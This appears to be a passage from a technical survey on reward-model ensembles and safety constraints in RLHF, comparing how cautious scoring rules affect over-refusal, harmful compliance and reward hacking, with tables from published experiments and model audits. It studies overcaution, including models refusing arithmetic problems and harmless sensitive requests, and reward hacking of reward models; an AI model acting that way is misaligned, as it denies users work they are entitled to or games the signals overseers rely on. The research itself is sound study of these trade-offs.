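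Clarification also raised the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply, by 4 percentage points for one model and 56 for another. A malicious user can give the same innocent explanation, and the model usually can't verify it. A test of a cautious objective should therefore measure both how readily the policy starts helping and how often that help becomes harmful. A single-turn benchmark gives the same score to a policy that keeps refusing and one that answers after a sentence of explanation.

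### Measuring blandness

Reply length is the easiest measure, but it does little to distinguish a precise short reply from an evasive one, or a detailed long reply from a padded one. Comparing lengths is most useful for checking other measures that length can distort.

Researchers can measure blandness more directly through specificity, by counting the names, dates and numbers in every hundred words. This would catch the loss of detail that Eisenstein and colleagues saw in summaries from models trained for factual consistency. But the count also rises when a model invents details. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, the WCO policy's false claim that Seattle's airport was 43 miles away would have raised its score.

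A checklist avoids this by crediting only relevant information, though someone has to decide what belongs on it. Zheng and colleagues built their checklist from the answers of five language models. An answer gets no credit for an expert detail that none of the five models mentioned, so the method may undervalue the unusual answers that a cautious objective is most likely to discourage.

Researchers can also sample several replies to the same request and measure how much their wording or meaning overlaps. Low diversity can be a sign of blandness, but ten correct answers to an arithmetic problem should agree. Ten different ways of saying "ask a pharmacist" would count as varied wording but still be useless. Bland replies are also alike across requests, which researchers could test by showing a judge one reply and ten related questions and asking which question it answers. If the reply were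 completely generic, the judge would be right only 10% of the time. Researchers would first have to edit replies that repeat the question, since these would give the answer away.

The hedging rate is the share of replies that contain disclaimers or qualifications. *DeflectBench* (2026), which tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, found that one model added disclaimers that undercut about a quarter of its outputs. A disclaimer may be appropriate on a fallacious argument, as it is when a model is unsure of a fact. Questions with known answers help separate useful hedges from needless ones. The model has become better at expressing doubt if caution adds hedges mainly to its wrong answers, but only vaguer if it adds as many to correct ones.

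Pairwise preference, in which a judge picks the better of two replies, can capture usefulness that no count detects. But judges tend to prefer longer replies, as the people who compared Reddit summaries did, so a policy can win more comparisons by padding its answers. Comparing only replies of similar length reduces this bias, but also removes cases where the extra length was useful. A win rate is also an average, so it can hide evasive replies on a few sensitive subjects.

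### What a fair test requires

To isolate the effect of caution, researchers should vary only the rule for combining the reward models' scores and keep the starting policy, prompts and reward models the same. They should compare the mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement between the models. The scores from all the reward models need a common zero point.

Researchers should also test several values of λ, the strength of the penalty, because it affects which responses UWO selects. Repeating the experiment with newly trained reward models would show how much the results depend on the particular ensemble.

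Measuring true quality requires a source independent of the ensemble, such as human judges, checkable answers or a model trained on different data. The main judge that Eisenstein and colleagues used would not meet this requirement.

Comparing policies after equal numbers of training steps can confuse caution with slower learning. Cautious scoring can shrink the reward differences between replies, which makes PPO change the policy more slowly. Suppose two objectives are equally good, so that at distance d from the starting model, either one produces a policy with a true quality of d(2 − 0.5d) that refuses 10 − 2d percent of harmless requests. They differ only in that the policy moves more slowly under the cautious objective.

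| | Distance | True quality | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 300 steps | 1.5 | 1.88 | 7.0% |
| Cautious, 300 steps | 0.8 | 1.28 | 8.4% |
| Ordinary, 1,000 steps | 3.5 | 0.88 | 3.0% |
| Cautious, 1,000 steps | 2.0 | 2.00 | 6.0% |

The policies do not differ in quality, reward hacking or refusal rate when they are compared at the same distance from the initial policy. When they are compared at the same number of training steps, worst-case optimization seems to reduce quality after 300 steps, and to prevent reward hacking but double the refusal rate after 1,000.

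Researchers should plot each result against KL divergence to compare methods at the same distance from the starting model. In best-of-n, using the same n for every method approximately matches this distance, but in PPO they have to save and measure the policy at many points. Matching is imperfect because two policies with the same average divergence may have changed on different prompts. It can also hide a practical benefit, since a method that stays near the starting model by itself is easier to use. Reporting each method's best result, with its KL penalty tuned on separate prompts, would show whether this benefit remains when ordinary training has a well-chosen penalty.

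At each point, the report should include rates of over-refusal, harmful compliance, blandness and reward hacking for the same policy, along with the starting model's rates. Otherwise, readers could mistake a fall in fabricated details for a loss of specificity, or a rise in evasive replies for a reduction in hacking.

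## Experiments that trade safety against helpfulness

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) comes closest to directly testing cautious scoring on harmful requests. The researchers trained reward models on a public dataset in which annotators picked the more helpful and honest reply for half of the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. The models' input didn't include which instruction the annotator had followed. The researchers call such missing information hidden context.

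When preference data mixes comparisons judged on helpfulness with comparisons judged on harmlessness, ordinary Bradley–Terry training provably ranks replies by Borda count, the average chance that a reply beats a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose the data is split equally between the two criteria. A reply explaining how to commit a crime would beat 90% of alternatives on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, while a refusal would beat 15% on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. The averages are 55% and 52.5%, so the reward model scores the explanation higher.

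### Scoring a reply by its low end

Distributional preference learning predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. One version predicts the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and fits them to the annotators' choices with

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. To be cautious, the researchers scored each reply at the 1st percentile of its distribution, which is μ − 2.33σ in the normal version.

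The experiments tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a language model into giving harmful help. Each test item paired a safe reply with a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of items on which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that annotators judged more helpful.

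| Reward model | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all labels | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, all labels | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, all labels | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
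| Evenly spaced scores, all labels | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, all labels | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end cut the jailbreak rate by a third in one version and by more than half in the other. It lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points in the first version and did not lower it in the second. But the second version was already two points less accurate than the ordinary reward model before it used the low end, so a developer switching from ordinary training would lose about two points either way.

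Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary reward model when judged by their means, so replacing the ordinary model with a cautious distributional one helped less than making a distributional model cautious. All the published jailbreak rates match whole numbers out of 187 items. If the test had 187 items, the cautious version of the normal-distribution model beat the ordinary reward model by nine items, which could easily be chance, and the cautious version of the other distributional model beat it by 22.

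The reward model trained only on harmlessness labels almost never preferred a harmful reply, but it judged helpfulness no better than a coin toss.

These figures all measure choices between two given replies. The researchers did not train a language model on the scores, so the results do not show how a trained policy would behave. Helpfulness accuracy also does not measure over-refusal, because a reward model could score a refusal above every specific answer about medicines and still match annotators' choices on two thirds of ordinary comparisons.

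### A set of reward models with different priorities

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, ran the same test with a set of reward models instead of a predicted distribution. Their method, POPL, starts with many random candidates and shuffles the preference data. It discards every candidate that gets the first comparison wrong, then does the same for the second, and continues until one is left. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, they all stay. POPL repeats this with new shuffles, making small random changes between rounds, to produce a varied set. When two comparisons conflict, the earlier one in the shuffle takes priority, so different members come to represent different goals.

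One experiment compared POPL with Bayesian reward extrapolation, an older method that samples many reward functions that all fit the data well under the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods varied only the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

| Set of reward models | Score used | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPL | Mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL | 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |
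| Bayesian | Mean | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| Bayesian | 10th percentile | 27.8% | 50.4% |

Most of POPL's advantage came from the variety of its ensemble members. Taking the mean across them beat the ordinary reward model by 7.5 percentage points, and using the 10th percentile instead added another 2.6. Eisenstein and colleagues had similarly found, in general preference data, that varying the pretraining helped more than aggregating cautiously.

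Across the two studies, caution did worst in the Bayesian experiment. Using the 10th percentile of the sampled reward functions changed the jailbreak rate by half a percentage point, probably a single item, and reduced helpfulness accuracy to chance. The functions may not have shared a zero point for each prompt, in which case their 10th percentile would mean little. They were also all fit to the same mixture of labels, so their scores may not have differed more on jailbreaks than on other prompts.

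### Conflicting goals instead of missing knowledge

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the spread they measured would remain even with unlimited data, unlike the disagreement in an ordinary ensemble. In the version that models scores as a normal distribution, the prompt and reply accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the labels were about helpfulness, and 77% when all were about harmlessness. With both kinds mixed together, the share fell to 53%, because the annotators wanted different things and this made the reward model less certain.

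Half of the labels came from each goal, so the bottom 1% of a reply's distribution should mostly reflect whichever goal rates the reply lower. A minimum taken across goals works the same way and gives the strictest goal a veto. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the two goals produce these invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean | Minimum |
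|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3.0 | −2.5 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| Refusal | −2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The mean selects the answer, while the minimum selects the refusal. But the minimum can also favor helpfulness. If the answer's harmlessness score were −1.5, the minimum would select the answer, because the refusal's helpfulness score would then be the lowest number in the table. The choice depends on how low each goal's scores can go, and therefore on the scale of the scores. A developer could make the policy more evasive just by doubling all the harmlessness scores.

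Developers may want one reward model's low score to veto a response to a request about weapons, but the veto is harder to defend when that score reflects a crude idea of harm.

### A limit on average harm

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, keeps the two goals apart. It uses a reward model for helpfulness and a second network, called a cost model, for harmfulness. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the cost model learns from comparisons of harmfulness and also from labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe. These labels give the cost a meaningful zero, with unsafe replies above it and safe ones below. The policy then maximizes its average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, under the condition

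average cost ≤ τ

with τ normally set to zero. During training, each reply earns its reward minus λ times its cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so the pressure to be harmless eases once the policy is safe enough. WCO has no such stopping point.

The limit applies only to the average. If nine replies each have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of 18, the average is zero and the policy meets the limit.

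Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, replaced the limit with a more pessimistic one:

average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

K is larger when developers demand more confidence and smaller when they sample more replies. After training, the method tests the policy on separate prompts and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is at or below the limit. Otherwise it returns no model. This keeps the chance of returning a policy that breaks the limit at or below a level the developers choose, such as 10%.

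The guarantee covers an unlucky choice of test prompts but not mistakes in the cost model, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It therefore guards against sampling error, whereas WCO guards against errors in the reward models. With enough test prompts, the nine harmless replies and one very harmful reply would still probably pass a test of average cost if their average were slightly below the limit.

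The experiments showed no loss of helpfulness. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the pessimistic policy's reply more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the pessimistic policy's reply more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. When both policies gave safe replies, the reward model scored the pessimistic policy's reply higher 70% of the time with Llama and 92% of the time with a Qwen model.

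The stricter limit can't itself explain this improvement. For a given τ, every policy that meets the pessimistic limit also meets the ordinary one, so tightening the limit can't raise the best achievable reward. Some other difference in training must explain the gain, and it could be masking a loss of helpfulness from the stricter limit. The experiments also tested limits stricter than zero, with one run for each. Safe RLHF broke the limits of −9 and −12, and the pessimistic method met them.

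### Putting more weight on the worst replies

A later version looks at the whole distribution of harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort a policy's replies by cost and compare them, rank by rank, with the starting model's. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of replies stay below. The policy has to satisfy

∫₀¹ w(q) · max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_policy(q)) dq ≥ κ

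The weights w set how much each rank of reply counts. Equal weights count every rank the same, while conditional value at risk counts only the most harmful replies. The formula leaves out ranks where the cost has risen, so in principle a policy could pass even if its worst replies became more harmful. The researchers report that these increases typically shrink toward zero as training converges.

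The experiments used 3-billion-parameter policies trained with seven weightings and three random seeds per weighting. The cost model scored safety and the reward model scored helpfulness. Only 55% of the starting model's replies were safe, so many of the test prompts evidently invited harmful ones.

| Training method | Safe replies | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
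| Equal weights | 92% | Similar |
| A single rank | 88% | Lower |
| Most harmful tail only | 97% | Lower |
| Weight rising in a straight line | 94% | Lower |
| Three other rising weightings | 96% | Similar |

Weighting only the tail of bad outcomes produced the highest rate of safe replies but made the policy less helpful. Three gentler weightings came within a point of that rate without a clear loss of helpfulness. The straight-line weighting also lost some helpfulness, and the single-rank version did worse than Safe RLHF on both safety and helpfulness, so helpfulness did not simply fall as the emphasis on bad outcomes grew.

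The same cost model was used to train and judge the policies, so they may have learned to exploit it. GPT-4o-mini also compared their replies with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts. It rated the tail-only policy less harmful in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%. For exponential weighting, one of the three gentler weightings, the figures were 28.0% and 19.9%. The tail-only policy's extra caution reduced its helpfulness without a visible safety benefit on new prompts.

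### When a larger penalty stops helping

Developers can also apply a limit on harm when they choose among sampled replies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and run best-of-n with the score

reward − λ · cost

A search using a small set of prompts finds the λ at which the average cost just meets the limit. The search is easy because average cost never rises as λ grows.

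An invented example shows how a larger λ can reduce helpfulness without improving safety. Suppose answering a harmless question has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and refusing it has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. Answering scores higher if λ is below 1. Suppose answering a harmful question has a reward of 3 and a cost of 8, and refusing it has a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. Refusing scores higher if λ is above 0.25. Any λ between 0.25 and 1 therefore handles both questions correctly. Above 1, the policy also refuses the harmless question, and safety on the harmful one doesn't improve because the policy already refused it.

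In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibrated λ was 0.6. With no penalty, best-of-n chose very harmful replies, and with a λ of 2.0 it lost helpfulness for only a marginal gain in harmlessness.

That result depends on using separate reward and cost models as judges. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same replies, its scores for best-of-n barely changed with λ. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities, and they recommend the separate models for measuring the tradeoff. If other language models judge the same way, a study that relies on one could miss a real loss of helpfulness. The high-confidence experiment used GPT-4 for part of its evaluation.

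### Refusals learned from surface words

Training can cause severe over-refusal without any pessimism about rewards. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to the examples that teach a model to refuse. One such example is a harmful request for instructions on breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents. Most of the words in this request are harmless, and a model that learns to refuse it may also learn to refuse harmless requests that contain them.

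In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests as harmless ones that kept the innocent details, such as asking how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Before safety training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these rewrites. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them, along with 96% of looser rewrites that had lost several of the original details. When harmless instructions made up most of the training weight, it refused 71% of the close rewrites and 45% of the loose ones.

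The remedy is to train on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. For the harmless part of the training data, the researchers compared 248 such requests with about 22,000 general instructions. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so the exact refusal rates are uncertain.

| Harmless training data | Refused: school mathematics | Refused: general conversation | Refused: OR-Bench, hard subset | Not refused: harmful requests |
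|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0% | 5.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| General instructions | 95.8% | 57.2% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Matched requests | 1.0% | 21.1% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

With general instructions, the model refused nearly every arithmetic problem. With the matched requests, most of these refusals disappeared, but the model answered more harmful requests. It also still refused general conversation four times as often as it had originally. Some of the increase in refusals on OR-Bench may be justified, since people consider many requests in its hard subset harmful.

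Reinforcement learning with a rule-based safety reward did less harm to ordinary use. The same Llama model refused no school mathematics problems, whether the harmless data were general instructions or matched requests. But it refused 98.5% of the OR-Bench subset after training with general instructions and 57.1% after training with matched requests.

The reward models in an ensemble could all learn the same surface cues from harmlessness labels. If every model gave low scores to answers that mention locks or drugs, replacing worst-case optimization with the mean would not prevent the resulting refusals.

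### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer differently

Changing the reward can lower over-refusal even when the data stay the same. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* argues that a model often refuses an ambiguous request because its reasoning never seriously considers what the request could mean. On harmful prompts, the paper's method therefore rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning, up to a cap, and separately rewards it for a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, the method rewards the model for being helpful.

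Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in this way and compared it with versions that used the same starting model, data and underlying scorers. They combined resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests into one score, where 1 is perfect. Rewarding only the answer gave 0.892. Adding the reward that checks the reasoning for harm, but applying the total to the whole output, gave 0.910. Applying each reward only to the part of the output it evaluates gave 0.930.

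The combined score is a quadratic mean, which favors unequal results. A model with 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for willingness to answer scores 0.906, while one with 0.9 for both scores 0.900. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much, if at all, refusals fell. Each final model was also an average of four training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The competing rewards method suggests that it matters where caution applies, since penalizing risky ideas everywhere may stop a model from working out that a request is harmless. Despite the name, competing rewards are not an ensemble whose members disagree about a reply.

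### Agents that act for users

Refusing a task can be unsafe when an AI agent uses tools to act. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to send firefighters to a burning building. The paper uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, in which a language model rates the agent's safety and helpfulness separately, each on a scale from 0 to 3.

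Plaut used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, and for both at once. Across all these versions, changes in safety and helpfulness had a negative linear relationship, with R² = 0.77 (a correlation of about −0.88). This is partly expected, since many versions were trained for only one of the two goals, but the versions trained for both at once also fell on the line.

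Helpfulness training after safety training left 84% of the safety gain intact, but safety training after helpfulness training erased nearly all of the helpfulness gain.

In a typical case, a user asked to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but didn't state the new dose. Before safety training, one model guessed 1,500 milligrams and changed the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Part of the measured loss of helpfulness therefore comes from asking a question that a careful assistant ought to ask. A total refusal typically scored 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, so useless caution can also lower the helpfulness score.

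The tasks do not force this tradeoff. An agent that gathers information and then acts safely can score 3 on both scales, and GPT-5.1 averaged 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness. In the training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01). Plaut does not determine why his models did not learn to do both. The cause could be DPO itself or a lack of data, since far fewer pairs were suitable for training on both goals together.

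### The missing comparison

Coste and colleagues, Fu and Xue, and Yan and colleagues trained some policies on an ensemble's mean and others on its minimum, but they measured gold scores, win rates or accuracy. None of the experiments in this section compared how often the two kinds of policy refused harmless requests, so they don't show how much WCO increases over-refusal.

The loss of helpfulness could be close to zero or quite large, depending on how the ensemble members differ. In the household cleaner example, suppose each reward model combines the two goals, with a weight on harmlessness that varies between members around an average of 0.5. If the weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, the answer's lowest score is −0.3 and the refusal's is −0.8, so WCO still selects the answer. It switches to the refusal only if the range is wider than 0.2 to 0.8. Reward models that differ only in their random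 seed learn from the same mixture of labels, so their weights would probably stay well inside that range. The weights of members trained on separate goals, or on annotators with very different standards, could fall outside it.

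## What released models show

Some developers have published how they combine reward scores when training models for release. The best-known recipes switch between reward models or average their scores, and none uses the lowest score in an ensemble.

### How developers combine the scores

Meta's Llama 2 had two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, each returning a score between 0 and 1. As Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2*, PPO used only one of the two scores for each reply:

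safety score, if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15

helpfulness score, otherwise

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe replies scored that low. The tags on prompts therefore mattered a great deal.

The rule resembles a minimum because a low safety score overrides a high helpfulness score. On tagged prompts, however, it can favor refusals more than a minimum would. Suppose a user asks a harmless question about medicines. An answer scores 0.80 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness, and a refusal scores 0.95 and 0.10. The minimum selects the answer, by 0.80 to 0.10. Llama 2's rule also selects the answer if the prompt is untagged, by 0.90 to 0.10. If the prompt is tagged, the rule uses only the safety scores and selects the refusal, by 0.95 to 0.80.

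Meta measured how false refusals changed as it added safety data to fine-tuning while keeping the helpfulness data the same. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, the false refusal rate rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless prompts that sounded risky, it rose from 15% to 27%. Meta did not vary the reward rule, so the experiment shows that safety examples can increase refusals but not what effect the switch to the safety score had.

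The system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, had an even larger effect. Röttger and colleagues found that, with Meta's original system prompt of a few sentences, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38.0% of XSTest's safe questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the prompt, the same model fully refused 14.0% and partially refused 15.6%, so the total fell by about half with no change to the model's training.

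Google's Gemma 3 used a different method. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models among its sources of reward, along with code execution and correct answers to mathematics problems. Ramé and colleagues (2024) introduced the technique in *WARM*. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their weights to make a single network. When the members' weights are close together,

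score from the averaged weights ≈ average of the members' scores

The method therefore approximates mean optimization while running only one reward model. It is not pessimistic, because the averaged network returns a single score that does not show how much the ensemble members disagreed. On a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Gemma 2, the previous generation, averaged the weights of policies rather than reward models, so its refusal rate does not reflect this technique.

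DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes another way of switching between reward models. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only the reward model for that dataset scored the replies. The developers added this score to rule-based rewards for correct reasoning, format and consistent language. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. They relied on this limit to guard against overoptimization and applied no penalty for uncertainty.

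### An audit of open-weight models

Hasan and Biswas collected more than 7.1 million replies from open-weight models, using OR-Bench, XSTest and two sets of prompts about demographic groups. One of those sets, BOLD, consists mostly of harmless sentence openings taken from Wikipedia. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labeled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. One of the researchers checked 50 XSTest cases where a second judge disagreed with the Llama model, and agreed with the Llama model in 47 of them.

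The table shows a selection of their results. The second and third columns are for OR-Bench.

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Complied with harmful requests | Refused BOLD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.38% | 0.00% | 8.87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 2.80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 0.53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26% | 4.36% | 0.01% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.88% | 0.00% | 2.34% |
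| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.85% | 4.30% | 0.20% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.91% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.00% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.62% |

The models refused between 0.04% and 40.70% of harmless OR-Bench requests and complied with between zero and 29.71% of harmful ones. Three Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, stayed below 1% on both measures. But the harmful requests in OR-Bench are mostly direct, and a model that refuses them may still comply when jailbroken.

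The Llama models seem to trade one error for the other, while Qwen 2.5 improved on one without getting worse on the other. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 10.38% to 0.26%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 4.36%. Between Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2.5, compliance with harmful requests fell from 4.30% to 0.16%, and the refusal rate for harmless requests was about the same in both.

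Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal behavior is stable within a model family, and they attribute this to the objectives used after pretraining. Their evidence for stability is thin. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, they compare Llama 2's refusal rate of 6.62% with Llama 3.1's 8.61%, but Llama 3, released between the two, refused 17.08%. Their tests for a difference between families were also not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance.

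A model's family name is also a poor guide to how it was trained. The two DeepSeek-R1 models in the audit are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on answers generated by the full R1. They did not go through R1's reinforcement learning, so training on R1's combined reward did not cause the 7-billion-parameter model's high rate of harmful compliance.

An average can also hide refusals concentrated on a few subjects. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate on that set. Llama 3 8B refused to answer a writer who expressed pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

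The audit's XSTest refusal rates need correcting before anyone compares them with other studies. Every published rate matches a whole number out of 450, the total number of safe and unsafe questions, and many can't be fractions of the 250 safe questions alone. Llama 2 7B's rate of 9.78%, for example, is 44 out of 450. If all 44 refusals were of safe questions, the true rate is 17.6%. That is much closer to what Röttger and colleagues found for the larger Llama 2 model without a system prompt, although they counted partial refusals separately.

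The margins of error on the OR-Bench refusal rates imply about 80,000 requests, so those rates cover the whole benchmark. Jordan's higher rates for newer models come from only the hard subset, so they do not show that over-refusal has become worse.

### Refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives results for five models on the same test. The test uses harmless prompts on sensitive subjects that a model should be willing to discuss, and a matching set of harmful prompts. Both sets cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt, and also tested four of them with the system prompt from its consumer app, Claude.ai.

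| Model | Refused harmless prompts, API | Refused harmless prompts, Claude.ai | Helped with harmful prompts, API | Helped with harmful prompts, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | – | 2.91% | – |

The last two columns are 100% minus the share of replies that Anthropic judged harmless. Its grading is deliberately strict. Many of Fable 5.1's failures resemble one case in which the model declined to name a drug dose but then explained how to inject more safely. Some people would consider that a helpful answer.

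The released models showed no consistent tradeoff between answering harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones. Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless prompts and helped with the most harmful ones on the API, but Mythos 5 refused almost as few harmless prompts and helped with the fewest harmful ones. Sonnet 5 refused the most harmless prompts but was not the safest.

The difference between 0% and 0.09% may also be chance. If the margins that Anthropic reports for harmful prompts are ordinary 95% intervals, they imply about 3,600 replies from Fable 5.1 on the API and about 53,000 from Opus 5. Zero refusals in 3,600 replies would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.08%. With rates this low, the test can detect a large increase in over-refusal but can hardly measure further improvement.

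The effect of the system prompt is much clearer. Adding it cut Fable 5.1's help with harmful prompts from 5.33% to 0.47% and raised its refusals of harmless ones from zero to 0.34%. All four models tested with and without the system prompt changed in the same directions. The weights were the same in both conditions, so reward during training can't explain the difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests and was slightly more likely than Opus 5 to help with harmful ones, mainly about illegal drugs. As an agent, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had earlier found the opposite shift in Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests on security-related coding tasks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but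 also refused more harmless ones.

These figures are comparable only within one column of one table. Anthropic updates its tests regularly, so even the same model's score can change between cards. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 therefore refused more often than the two earlier models on that version of the test, but comparing its 0.23% with Fable 5.1's 0% would mix two versions. A developer's own test also can't rank its models against another company's unless both companies use the same prompts and the same definition of a refusal. Jordan's study is better for that comparison because it gave identical requests to models from three developers.

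### Refusals that the model did not write

Anthropic ran the tests in the table without the filters it uses in production. Outside testers usually encounter both the model and the filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that classifiers checked whether each prompt sent to Fable 5 involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered them instead. API users received a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

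Filters could explain why Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts in Anthropic's test but 17.4% of the medical exam questions used by Okonkwo and colleagues. The two sets of prompts also differed, so filters may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If Fable 5.2 refuses a harmless biology question that Mythos 5.2 answers under otherwise identical conditions, the safeguards caused the refusal, and no change to the reward model would fix it.

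### Why refusal rates do not identify the reward rule

Even refusals written by the model itself have several possible causes. Developers train on examples of refusals, and Xue and colleagues found in controlled experiments that such examples alone could make a model refuse harmless requests. Written policies also determine which replies annotators or automated judges prefer. Anthropic says that post-training for Fable 5.1 aimed at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, but its account of the training process gives no formula for combining rewards. Most laboratories do not publish one.

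Over-refusal in a released model is not evidence that its developers used worst-case scoring, or that such scoring would cause over-refusal in other models. Llama 2 comes closest to a test case because its rule for combining helpfulness and safety scores is public, but Meta did not release an otherwise identical model trained on the average of the two scores.

A fall in refusals is equally hard to interpret. Suppose a developer adopts WCO, which raises over-refusal by three percentage points, and in the same release adds harmless training requests that resemble harmful ones, which lowers it by eight. The published refusal rate falls by five points, which hides the increase from WCO. Among other changes, Meta's Llama 3.1 replaced PPO with DPO and added borderline prompts to its safety data. It refused about a third as many harmless OR-Bench requests as Llama 2, but the audit's results cannot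 show how much of that drop came from the new training method and how much from the new data.
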